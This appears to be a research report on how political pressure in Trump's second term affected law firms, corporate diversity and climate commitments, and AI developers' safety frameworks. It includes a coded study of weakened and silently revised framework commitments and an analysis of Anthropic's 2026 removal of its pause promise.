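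Of the six law firms that Trump punished, only Paul Weiss settled, according to *Ethics & Independence in Trump's War on Big Law*. Perkins Coie, WilmerHale, Jenner & Block and Susman Godfrey sued, and all four won in the trial courts. Eight other firms that had not received an order settled to avoid punishment. Together the nine pledged $940 million of free legal work for causes that Trump approved of. The punished firms probably had more reason to fight, because they had already suffered much of the damage and had something to challenge in court. Nobody has a full list of the firms that officials threatened, so the share that gave in is unknown.

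Large law firms took on suits against the federal government less often early in Trump's second term than in his first. Reuters searched federal court dockets for suits under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people generally use to challenge federal agencies' decisions. The 50 largest firms by revenue represented plaintiffs in almost 9% of 3,400 such suits in his first term, but in only about 3% of the 865 filed in his second by summer 2025. Part of this drop occurred because more suits were being filed overall. The number the firms took on fell by less, from about six a month to a little over four.

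Other counts are harder to explain that way. The 100 largest law firms handled about 2.5% of immigration suits during a surge in Trump's first term and 0.6% during a similar surge in 2025. The Washington Post's *Nation’s biggest law firms back off from challenging Trump policies* found that large firms' share of suits against Trump's executive orders fell from roughly 75% to 15% between similar periods of his two terms.

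Some law firms began avoiding politically risky work before Trump issued his orders against law firms. Two weeks into his second term, Winston & Strawn declined to represent FBI agents who feared reprisals for investigating the Capitol riot, three people told ProPublica. A police accountability group said that a large firm stopped attending its planning calls as soon as Trump won the election in November 2024. Many firms told the founder of another civil rights group that they lacked capacity, but lawyers at those firms then told the founder privately that this was untrue. If AI developers behave similarly, their stated reasons for changing a policy will be weak evidence of their actual reasons.

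Law firms kept doing about as much pro bono work (free legal help), but they probably changed which clients they took on. Firms in the Pro Bono Institute's *2026 PBI Law Firm Challenge Report* (2026) did 5.14 million hours of pro bono work in 2025. This was 3.53% of their billable hours, down only 0.18 percentage points from 2024. Willkie (2026), a firm that settled, reported ranking 18th in the country by average pro bono hours, with many more of its lawyers taking part. Reuters found that 17 of the 50 largest firms had rewritten their descriptions of pro bono work to omit contentious areas such as immigration and racial justice, while at least three had added causes the administration favoured, such as helping veterans.

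Some lawyers kept working against the administration in secret. At least three firms agreed to research threats to Washington's local self-government for the advocacy group DC Appleseed on condition that it not name them. The group's director, Vanessa Batters-Thompson, had reviewed at least 1,000 pro bono agreements over 15 years and told Reuters she had never seen such a condition. She said in Law360's *BigLaw Shying Away From Some Pro Bono Work 'Out Of Fear'* that many more lawyers now wanted to be a "silent partner". Reuters identified firms by the email addresses on court filings, so its count would miss this help, and some of the retreat it measured must be work that firms continued in secret. But confidential research can't fully replace having a large firm sign the complaint and pay for years of litigation.

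The firms that sued kept taking cases against the government. Perkins Coie replaced Kirkland & Ellis, which had settled, as the advocacy group Lambda Legal's partner in challenging the ban on transgender people in the military. Some firms that settled also went on to oppose the government. Milbank joined a suit against Trump's tariffs, and Skadden sued over a visa for a crime victim. These look like exceptions, since Political Wire's *Law Firms That Capitulated to Trump Are On the Sidelines* (2026) notes that the *New York Times* still found the firms that had settled largely absent in October 2026.

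The comparison doesn't prove that settling caused firms to withdraw. A firm willing to sue the president over its own treatment was probably more willing to sue him for others, and some firms that settled may already have decided to avoid such cases. Winning in court did little to reassure the firms that had not sued. ProPublica reported in 2025 that Trump had issued no new orders against firms since April and had lost all four initial cases, but that large firms remained wary. The government is still appealing. It told the court in March 2026 that it would drop the appeals, then reversed that decision and argued the case in May.

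The deals are hard for outsiders to check. *Pro Bono Publico Versus Pro Bono Presidential* (2025) notes that they appear to be unwritten and that even the parties may not agree on the terms. When Democratic lawmakers asked Skadden for details, it replied in three sentences, according to Law360's *Dems Slam Skadden's 'Nothing To See Here' Trump Deal Reply*. CBS News' *Law firm that reached deal with Trump has provided nearly $12 million* (2026) reported that Kirkland eventually disclosed nearly $12 million of free work for the administration. Marc Elias, a prominent opponent of the deals, writes in *Big Law sold out to save itself* that Kirkland was the first of the nine firms to do so.

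Sources disagree about whether settling was good business. Brad Karp, the chairman of Paul Weiss, had to decide before any firm had won a permanent injunction, and he told colleagues that resisting could have destroyed Paul Weiss by driving clients away. *Fealty Oaths* argues that, given their economics, the firms did not need to give in. At least 11 large companies reportedly moved work away from firms that had settled, but Best Law Firms' *Trump’s Campaign Against Big Law Isn’t Over* describes the overall effect on business as muted.

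### Which response is most common

| Group | Public statements | Conduct | Evidence about conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks that left Texas | Apparently unchanged | Lost public contracts, apparently to keep their policies | The exits are public, but lending decisions mostly are not |
| Companies with climate targets | Quieter, though not in US filings | Most seem to have kept their targets | Mainly the companies' own accounts |
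| Companies with diversity programmes | Much quieter | Some cut programmes and others renamed them | Weak, with fewer companies giving data to outsiders |
| Large law firms that did not sue | Quieter | Fewer suits against the government, with some secret help | Good for lawsuits, poor for confidential work |
| Law firms that sued | Openly opposed the government | Kept taking cases against it | Good for lawsuits |

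Companies most often responded by talking less. The diversity counts cover most of the largest American companies, and several independent counts show the same trend. It is much harder to tell how often companies also stopped acting. The best evidence of changed conduct comes from law firms, perhaps because their lawsuits are public records. If hiring decisions were as easy to search as court dockets, researchers might have found a similar retreat there, or they might equally have found that most programmes continued under other names.

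Few large companies seem to have carried on with both, although unchanged policies attract less attention than deleted ones. The clearest examples are the four law firms that sued. They had already been punished, and a law firm can represent itself, or find a sympathetic firm to do it, more easily than most companies can.

### How far this carries over to AI developers

An AI developer that restricts how a government customer can use its models is in a similar position to the law firms, because officials see when it refuses a contract term, just as they see a firm's signature on a complaint. Promises about a developer's own testing are more like diversity programmes, because the company can continue the practice after deleting its description, or cut the practice and leave a reassuring description in place.

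There are far fewer leading AI developers than large law firms. When the biggest firms withdrew, smaller ones and the four that had sued took over some of their cases. A small AI company can't take over a larger one's safety commitments in the same way, because it can't test or restrict a model it doesn't control. Small numbers might also make it easier for developers to resist together, but the law firms' experience is discouraging. Kirkland proposed a coalition to other firms under federal scrutiny, and three joined. They used it to strengthen their position in negotiations with the administration, and then each pledged $125 million of free work.

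Excluding a supplier also hurts a government more when it has few others, as Texas borrowers found when five underwriters left. That gives a leading AI developer some bargaining power, though probably less if its rivals will accept a term it has refused.

Developers depend on government contracts to different degrees, so they should respond differently at first. The diversity counts suggest that these differences may not last, since financial companies cut later than the rest but ended up at a similar level. Like Anthropic, the law firms had more at stake than their direct sales to the government. They feared that private clients would leave to protect their own federal business. A developer that sells mainly to defence contractors has the same problem, even if it has never signed a Pentagon contract.

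The largest difference is probably that silence could hurt an AI developer's sales. A retailer can sell the same goods after removing a page about diversity, but a developer that sells partly on a reputation for safety would lose part of its sales pitch, and perhaps a reason that some researchers work there. Law firms similarly use pro bono work to attract graduates, and some of those that settled lost lawyers over the settlements. Seven partners left Willkie for Cooley, which had represented a firm that sued. The risk to sales and hiring gives developers a stronger reason than most companies have to keep talking about safety, but a weaker reason to be specific, since vague wording may reassure the same customers.

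The pro bono figures suggest that a developer could keep its safety framework the same length and its safety team the same size while moving effort away from whatever officials disliked, so measuring length or team size could miss the effect. Measuring too early could also miss it. In their annual reports, many companies changed their wording in the first year and dropped the subject in the second. Less than a year has passed since Anthropic was punished, so even a careful comparison of developers' documents now could miss much of the eventual effect.

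## How the wording of safety frameworks has changed

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of AI developers' safety frameworks one promise at a time, because a company can weaken a promise just by changing "will" to "may". Counting words, which was enough to show how quickly large American companies stopped mentioning diversity, would reveal much less about these frameworks. When developers changed an existing promise, they weakened or removed it about three-quarters of the time, and their own summaries often didn't make this clear. However, most of the weakening came before the government punished Anthropic, and the few revisions since then don't show that it has sped up.

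### How the study counts promises

Zhu collected the frameworks of the twelve developers that published one after the Seoul summit, along with any statements the companies made about their revisions. Seven of them had published more than one version by September 2026: Anthropic, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) and Naver, a South Korean internet company. The main results cover twelve revisions at these seven companies. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and Nvidia had issued only one version each, so they don't affect the results, although their frameworks had not become vaguer either.

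Zhu compared individual commitments, meaning statements in which a company binds itself to a practice at any strength from "must" to "may". For each commitment in an older version, Zhu looked for its counterpart in the newer one and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Zhu then searched the newer version for added commitments. The full comparison produced 710 entries.

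A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how firmly the company is bound, what it will disclose, or what must follow from a test result. Rewording with the same force doesn't count. Deleting an item from a list is material if the list begins with "including", but not if it begins with "for example", because the rule that the item illustrated still stands.

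When a commitment became stricter in one way and looser in another, Zhu recorded it as weakened. This raises the share of changes counted as weakening only slightly, from 70% without the 54 mixed cases to 75% with them.

### What developers weakened

Developers materially changed 306 existing commitments, and they weakened, removed or relocated 230 (75%) of those. The 75% excludes roughly another 230 commitments that developers left unchanged in their revisions and 173 new ones that they added. If every addition counted as a strengthening, the 230 weakened, removed or relocated commitments would make up 48% of all material changes.

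New commitments don't necessarily make up for weakened ones. Meta's April 2026 revision added 57 commitments, more than any other revision, but it also changed the company's response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta still has to reduce the risk before deploying the model. But outsiders can easily see whether a company has released a model, and would struggle to judge whether its mitigations are good enough.

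Many frameworks also became less specific. Stelling and colleagues tracked changes that two companies made to their frameworks while the team was scoring those frameworks. In September 2025 DeepMind changed its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The old text gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example, and the new text refers only to "historical rates". DeepMind also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", and changed a promise that safety arguments "will be updated" to say that they may be updated if necessary. In August 2025 xAI dropped a commitment to have qualified outsiders test its safeguards. It also changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately in some cases to a statement that it "may notify" them.

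Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. They point out that a company might simplify its public document while improving what it does internally, or might have learned that an earlier promise was badly designed. Outsiders can't tell which happened unless the company explains the change.

Some later changes that made frameworks less detailed have fairly ordinary explanations. In February 2026 Microsoft moved from reviewing its framework every six months to every twelve, citing alignment with "regulatory obligations" in its change log. The EU's code of practice requires a review at least every twelve months, so Microsoft may simply have relaxed its promise to match that minimum. In June 2026 xAI dropped a numerical limit on how often a model could be dishonest in a test called MASK and replaced it with a general standard for "systemic risk", a term from European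 AI law. In July Naver, which has little obvious reason to fear Washington, dropped a rule that required a new assessment whenever a model's performance rose sixfold.

### What the companies' own accounts left out

A silent revision is a material change that the developer does not identify in its own account of the revision, such as a change log or an announcement. Zhu counted a change as announced if someone who read only that account would learn that a particular commitment had changed and in which direction. If the developer named the commitment or the group it belonged to, but did not say how it had changed, Zhu counted the change as partially announced. For instance, Microsoft wrote in its change log of "adjusting" the review schedule but did not say that reviews would become less frequent.

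xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. The other eight revisions contained 392 material changes, of which 140 were announced, 134 partially announced and 118 silent. Zhu calculates two rates from these:

Strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes = (118 + 134) / 392 = 64%

Lenient rate = silent / all material changes = 118 / 392 = 30%

The strict rate is more useful for finding out what a company still promises, while the lenient rate is closer to what most people would mean by a company keeping quiet. The difference between them consists of changes that an attentive reader could find by comparing the two texts.

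On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures are nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. Companies therefore mentioned the subject of a weakened promise about as often as that of a strengthened one, but they were less likely to say which way the promise had changed when it was weakened. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive and suggests that the people who write change logs may simply be keen on what they have added.

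OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) announced "stronger requirements" for reducing severe risks, but by Zhu's count, the company weakened 30 of the 32 existing commitments that it changed. In one of these, OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models. The new version only gives OpenAI the option of using third-party evaluators, and none of the twelve items in its change log mentions this change. The log does include the clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, which is probably the change that critics would most want to know about.

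Even a long explanation of changes to a safety framework can omit many of them. Anthropic's account of version 3.0, issued in February 2026, runs to more than 14,000 words and explains why the company loosened promises it had made on its own. Stelling and colleagues cite it as an example of a company explaining itself openly. Yet the account did not fully identify 58 of the 86 material changes, including 27 that it did not mention at all. One of those 27 was the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Readers would have had to compare the documents line by line to find out everything Anthropic had given up.

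Anthropic published a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit, for five of the eight revisions to its safety framework, but not for version 3.0, the largest revision. It also moved security audit commitments into a separate compliance document without saying so in its account of the changes. That document has its own change log, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so outsiders can't check the log against them.

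Some companies have also changed a framework without giving it a new version number. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced. Two of the differences were material, both in a Meta document from March 2025. One of them narrowed the framework's scope so that it no longer covered models that only matched the most capable ones available.

### How reliable the coding is

A Claude model did much of the first round of coding, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually. No other person coded the documents independently. Zhu instead had the same model repeat the work three times, re-examined the 249 entries where any run differed from the existing codes, and gave a sample of 50 to two other Claude models.

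The models' classifications mostly agreed on whether a promise had become weaker. In the sample, the share of weakenings was 78% and 77% for the two additional models, compared with 85% in Zhu's coding. Agreement was much lower on whether a company had announced a change or only partially announced it, and fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The lenient rate also fell from 53% to 30% during the re-examination, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The finding that most changes weakened a commitment is therefore fairly secure, but the lenient rate could easily change again.

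The rates also depend on how finely Zhu divides the text. A company that loosens five related promises and describes them in one sentence may add five silent changes to the total. When Zhu instead counted whole sections, and treated a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

All the AI models used to code the changes were made by Anthropic, whose revisions account for 117 of the 306 changed commitments. The coding doesn't seem to favour the company, since the share of its changes coded as weakenings is the second highest among the seven companies. Removing any one company leaves the overall share of weakenings between 67% and 78%. A second human coder would be more useful than another run of the same model.

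### How well companies kept their 2023 promises

Weakening a commitment matters less if companies were already ignoring it. Wang and colleagues' study of the 2023 White House commitments provides a baseline from before Trump's second term. The team turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using excerpts from the original wording, and searched material published by the end of 2024 for evidence that each of the 16 signatories had met them. Two of the researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

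OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%. The remaining ten ranged from IBM at 53% to Apple at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated images and audio, averaging 92%, but some got full marks because they made no such products. They scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft, where 11 of the 16 got zero. The paper gives the average for this category as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure is possible because none of the other five companies met more than two of the three indicators. A company may have good reasons not to publish its security arrangements, so a zero in this category is weak evidence of neglect.

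Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. The government had asked for these promises and nobody was punishing companies for making them, yet public evidence that companies kept them was already incomplete. A low score in 2026 would therefore not by itself show that companies had become afraid of retaliation. Researchers would need to score the same companies again and find that public evidence had disappeared.

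### Does weakening follow political exposure?

If fear of officials caused the weakening, the companies with the most to lose should have weakened their frameworks most, and the weakening should have sped up after the penalties of 27 February 2026. Zhu didn't test this, but the study's counts can be totaled by company.

| Company | Revisions traced | Of which after 27 February 2026 | Existing commitments changed | Weakened, removed or moved | Share | New commitments |
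|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 0 | 32 | 30 | 94% | 10 |
| Anthropic | 2 | 0 | 117 | 103 | 88% | 48 |
| Naver | 1 | 1 | 15 | 11 | 73% | 9 |
| Microsoft | 1 | 0 | 13 | 9 | 69% | 8 |
| xAI | 4 | 1 | 66 | 43 | 65% | 22 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 1 | 39 | 23 | 59% | 19 |
| Meta | 1 | 1 | 24 | 11 | 46% | 57 |

Anthropic, the company in open conflict with the government, weakened one of the largest shares. But the share was already 82% in its October 2024 revision, when Joe Biden was president and the government was encouraging safety frameworks. That revision replaced a commitment to pause training or delay release if safety measures fell behind with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". OpenAI's 94% dates from April 2025, ten months before the penalties. Microsoft, a major federal contractor, weakened a slightly smaller share than Naver, although recoding a single Microsoft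 change would reverse their order.

The timing doesn't fit the retaliation theory either. Zhu split the revisions at 1 January 2026, when California's disclosure law took effect, and found that 78% were weakenings before that date and 72% after. If the revisions are split at the date of the penalties instead, the share falls from 82% (178 of 217) to 58% (52 of 89). The silent share hardly changes, from 65% to 64% on the strict reading.

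The drop to 58% depends heavily on how one classifies Anthropic's version 3.0. The company published it three days before the penalties, on the day Hegseth delivered his ultimatum and after weeks of public argument. If it counts as a revision made under threat, the shares return to 78% and 72%. Weakening does not become more common under either split.

However, there are too few revisions to rule out an effect. Companies published only four of the twelve after the penalties, and only two companies published revisions both before and after them. DeepMind's share of weakenings fell from 74% to 38%, while xAI's rose from 59% to 71%. The 306 changes also aren't independent, because one decision to make a document less prescriptive can weaken ten commitments at once. Comparing companies doesn't help much either, because Anthropic would have had a two-in-seven chance of coming first or second even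 if the shares had nothing to do with politics.

Developers may also have changed their wording before the penalties, or may do so later. Some law firms became cautious as soon as Trump won the 2024 election, and AI developers could have done the same. An early change like that would be hard to detect, because only one of the twelve revisions, Anthropic's from October 2024, predates his second term, and there is almost nothing else to compare the later ones with. The corporate reports on diversity suggest that the larger cuts might come in the second year.

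This particular fear would also be hard to detect in the frameworks, because the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over usage restrictions. None of Zhu's nine categories of commitment deals specifically with government customers. A developer could have removed every limit on military use from its contracts and usage policy without changing any of the wording Zhu counted.

Companies' descriptions of their changes are more informative. Companies tended to be less clear about weakening their promises than about strengthening them. A developer that weakened its promises to please an administration hostile to safety rules would have some reason to publicize the change, so this pattern suggests that companies worried more about disappointing customers, employees or safety advocates than about displeasing the administration. They could have told officials privately, but then the public documents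 would look the same whether or not politics had played a part.

The frameworks contain clearer evidence of competitive pressure than of political pressure. Besides OpenAI's clause on rivals, DeepMind's September 2025 version lets the company consider how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors have already released, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. A company could cite competition to hide a political motive, but DeepMind and OpenAI adopted their clauses before the dispute with Anthropic became public.

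The companies that weakened their frameworks most may have done so because they had made earlier and more detailed promises. Such promises are more likely to need correcting, and they give a company more to remove. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their first frameworks in 2023, before most others, and had the best records in the White House study. Stelling and colleagues also gave Anthropic their highest score, 34%. With only seven companies, this explanation is as hard to test as the political one.

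Fortune reported a change with a more obvious political side. In April 2025 OpenAI removed the risk of models manipulating people from its framework and said it would handle that risk through its terms of service, by restricting the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying. OpenAI thus gave up a commitment about its own testing but kept a usage restriction, the kind of promise that later got Anthropic into trouble. A company anxious to avoid political subjects might have dropped the matter altogether.

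### Revisions outside the main count

Anthropic issued four more versions between April and July 2026. Zhu left them out of the twelve because the company published a redline for each, but traced the first, version 3.1, separately. Anthropic (2026) described that version as making two minor updates that did not significantly change the policy's substance. Zhu found five material changes among 61 commitments, of which four weakened a commitment and one added a new one. Both descriptions may be fair, since Zhu's definition of a material change includes small changes to a single commitment.

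At least one later revision strengthened outside control. At the end of April, two months after the penalties, version 3.2 let Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, request external reviews of the company's Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. In May, version 3.3 changed the threshold for models that could help develop new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic wrote in its summary that the new threshold would "better track the threat model of concern", but readers have to check the redline to find out whether a model is now more or less likely to cross it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report.

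Through these revisions, Anthropic, the company that the government punished, kept publishing its framework, showed every edit and gave outsiders a somewhat larger role. This is evidence against a simple retreat. Nobody has yet coded versions 3.2 to 3.4 the same way as the others, so it remains unknown whether the promises became weaker or stronger overall.

Since Zhu finished collecting documents in September, the notable changes have been outside the numbered frameworks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company removed a goal on 19 October because it had met it. The goal was to build an internal system that was at least as good as all the participants in its public bug bounty at finding ways round its chemical and biological safeguards. Anthropic archived the original wording and explained the result. A simple count of deleted promises would include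 this removal as a loss, so some of the removals in such counts may be promises that companies have kept.

In November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. These are specific promises that outsiders could ask about later, and Amodei made them publicly nine months after the penalties. But they appeared in an essay on a personal website, so a researcher who studied only framework texts would miss them, and would also miss it if Anthropic quietly stopped following them.

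## Did political pressure cause Anthropic's February 2026 policy change?

Hegseth's ultimatum over military use almost certainly didn't cause Anthropic to drop its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 24 February 2026, the same day as the ultimatum, but it had been preparing the change for some time. Politics probably had a slower influence, because Washington had passed no rules to hold Anthropic's rivals to the same standard and Anthropic was unwilling to stop while they carried on. The change is still the most likely case of a political threat making a developer give up a safety promise, if there has been one.

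### What Anthropic removed, kept and added

Anthropic had already narrowed its promise to pause in October 2024, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept part of it. That version grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 safeguards are meant to protect against people with basic scientific training who want a model's help to make weapons such as pathogens, and against most criminals who might try to steal the model. If a model in training turned out to need ASL-3 security that Anthropic did not yet have, the company would pause training until that security was in place.

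By 2026 this clause had little remaining effect, because Anthropic had introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. The promise that still mattered was a more general one not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic had not fully defined the next level, ASL-4, but said it would include protection against model theft by attackers with the resources of a state. If the company couldn't provide that protection in time, it would have had to stop.

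Under a footnote in the old policy, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund conclude that all the old commitments were therefore conditional in principle, although many readers had taken the pause to be binding and Anthropic had not corrected them.

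Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the company's own plans, which it intends to carry out whatever its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. Several of the old requirements are now recommendations, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing or delaying | Pause training if the required security is missing | Delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if every rival at the same level has strong safeguards |
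| Chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 if a model could help novices, and probably ASL-4 if it could help expert teams | At least ASL-3 protections in both cases, covering more uses in the second |
| Theft by state-level attackers | Protection required once AI could dramatically speed up AI research | Protection recommended for the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | First threshold at a model that could replace an entry-level researcher | Single threshold at a model that could fit two years of progress into one |
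| Public risk assessment | Summaries when Anthropic deploys a model | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering some internal models |
| Outside review | A roughly yearly check that the company followed its procedures | The same check, plus public review of heavily redacted reports on the most capable models |

The remaining promises to delay are hard to trigger. They apply only if Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or strong evidence that all such competitors can contain the risk. If three rivals are careful and a fourth isn't, neither condition holds. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions are met. According to Williams and Freund, the old policy started with strong safeguards that Anthropic could lower if rivals had weaker ones, while the new one starts with weaker safeguards that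 it will raise if rivals do the same or if it is well ahead.

Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place. It also kept its anonymous channel for staff to report violations and its promise not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees raising safety concerns. It did remove some smaller items. Version 3.0 no longer lists nuclear and radiological weapons among the risks, and Williams and Freund found no explanation for this in the policy. In version 2.2, Anthropic had also promised to notify a US government body when a model needed more than the basic ASL-2 protections, and version 3.0 has no equivalent. Anthropic may have moved that duty to another document, but a wish to please Washington does not easily explain deleting it.

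### Was it the ultimatum?

News coverage reported the policy change alongside the Defense Department's threats. The full headline of Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* adds "Amid Threats from the U.S. Department of Defense". But "amid" describes the timing, which is weaker evidence that the threats caused the change than it appears.

Anthropic could not have written version 3.0 in response to the meeting with Hegseth. It published the 19-page policy together with its first Risk Report and a roadmap of safety goals, and Anthropic's archive dates the wording of one of those goals to 19 February, five days earlier. The old policy also required the board to approve any revision after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. (CNN's report puts the ultimatum on the same day as the new policy in one passage and a day earlier in another, but an extra day would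 make no difference.)

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, said when it came out that he had first pushed for the change in February 2025. The Pentagon signed its agreement with Anthropic that July, and the two sides began arguing about usage restrictions in the autumn. Karnofsky had an interest in presenting the change as principled, but he also took personal responsibility for something he expected to upset people, which makes his account more credible. But Anthropic's leaders might still have resisted his proposal for most of a year and agreed only after the Pentagon dispute had made them nervous. No public source gives the date they agreed to drop the pause.

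Duffy and Eadicicco's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* cites an unnamed source who said the change had nothing to do with the Pentagon talks. This is weak evidence, since anyone sympathetic to Anthropic would have said so even if it were false.

The content of the policy is better evidence. Version 3.0 didn't change the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which were in Anthropic's usage policy and contracts, so it gave Hegseth nothing he had asked for. If Anthropic meant it as a more general gesture of goodwill, it chose the accompanying text badly. On the day of the ultimatum, Anthropic complained in its announcement of "an anti-regulatory political climate". The new policy says that third parties should oversee all the leading developers, possibly through national regulation. It also adds a requirement that would irritate an administration opposed to such rules. If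 Anthropic justifies going ahead with a risky model partly by pointing to the risks that other developers' models already pose, it must report what it has done to encourage regulation.

### Why the refusal matters

Two days later Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon's demand. A company acting out of fear would be expected to give up the promise that officials were threatening to punish it for keeping. Anthropic kept that promise and gave up one that Hegseth's demand did not mention.

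The earlier model helps to explain this. It compares a promise's benefit with the burden of keeping it plus the expected punishment. Suppose, for illustration, that each promise benefits Anthropic by 10 units and that punishment would set it back by 20. Keeping the military limits is a burden of only 1 unit but carries a 40% chance of punishment, so Anthropic has a net gain of 1 (10 − 1 − 8). Keeping the pause promise carries only a 5% chance of punishment but is a burden of 12 units, so Anthropic has a net loss of 3 (10 − 12 − 1 = −3). Even if the government posed no threat, Anthropic would still lose 2 units by keeping the pause promise.

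Anthropic's promise to pause development was probably a greater burden than its two limits on the use of Claude, though the actual burdens are unknown. Karnofsky thought that meeting the next security level in time might require stopping development for years or restricting it almost as severely. The Pentagon said it did not want to use Claude for either prohibited purpose, so keeping those limits was burdensome mainly because of how the government might react.

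The refusal doesn't rule out fear altogether. Anthropic may have wanted to reduce friction elsewhere so that it could hold firm on the two limits it cared about most. The new policy may also have made the refusal more necessary, because Anthropic had dropped its best-known promise on Tuesday and would have looked much worse to its staff and customers if it had given up two more by Friday. Duffy and Eadicicco report that, on that same Tuesday, AI researchers praised the company's stand on the two limits.

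### Politics without a threat

Anthropic named politics as a reason for the rewrite. It wrote that policy had moved towards "prioritizing AI competitiveness and economic growth", and that discussion of safety had made little progress at the federal level. When it wrote the first policy in 2023, it hoped that by the time its models reached the higher thresholds, governments would see the dangers and help with safeguards that no company could manage alone. By 2026 it no longer expected this to happen without a long effort.

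Anthropic gave up a promise partly because officials had not made other companies keep it. That is a political cause, but it works differently from fear of retaliation, which leads a company to give up a promise because keeping it might anger officials. Anthropic could have made the same change under a friendly government that was slow to legislate.

The announcement may overstate how much the political climate contributed to the change. Karnofsky regretted the lack of interest in strict regulation but said it was nothing new, and that the revision was mainly an attempt to fix design flaws. California, New York and the European Union had also begun to require companies to publish safety frameworks, and Anthropic counts those rules among its policy's successes. But a company can comply with them without promising ever to pause development, so they did little to reassure Anthropic that its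 rivals would pause.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's leaders worried about angering officials. In an October 2026 reply to a critic, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei said Anthropic had supported California's law when doing so was "politically perilous to the company". He was listing sacrifices to defend the company's record, so he had reason to exaggerate the danger. Even so, the company supported the law in 2025 despite seeing a political risk. Shortly before the ultimatum, it also gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that campaigns for AI safeguards. A company trying to avoid attention from an administration hostile to AI rules would probably not have made that donation.

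### Competition and the limits of testing

Anthropic's main argument in the new policy was that if one developer paused while others moved ahead with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that "this situation has not yet arisen", so Anthropic gave up the promise before the promise had made it fall behind.

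*Hegseth issues an ultimatum to 'woke AI' startup Anthropic* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that nobody would benefit if the company stopped training models. Kaplan presented this as a concern for safety, not a fear of losing business. These motives are difficult to separate, because a company that believes it must stay at the frontier to make AI safer has a safety reason for almost anything that keeps it there. Amodei has been more direct about the money. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company faced "commercial pressure" and that its strict safety measures made it harder to compete, Angelo reports.

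Anthropic's rivals partly matched it. In its announcement, Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that some companies copied its filters for questions about biological weapons. The announcement is more positive than the account by Duffy and Eadicicco, who write that the company now suggests its hoped-for "race to the top", in which developers compete to be safer, has not happened. But Anthropic had no assurance that its rivals would stop at the higher thresholds.

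Anthropic also gave technical reasons. It had expected tests to show fairly clearly when a model became dangerous, but found a wide "zone of ambiguity". Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing didn't prove that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial didn't settle the question. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. One company alone might also be unable to provide some of the safeguards. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that describes its highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

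These problems are real, but they don't by themselves explain why Anthropic removed the pause. When Anthropic couldn't tell whether a model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold, it treated the model as if it had and added the safeguards. It could have kept the same rule for ASL-4. A promise to pause until safeguards are ready is most useful when the safeguards are very difficult to develop. That difficulty became a reason to drop the promise only because Anthropic was competing with other developers and wasn't prepared to wait while they went ahead.

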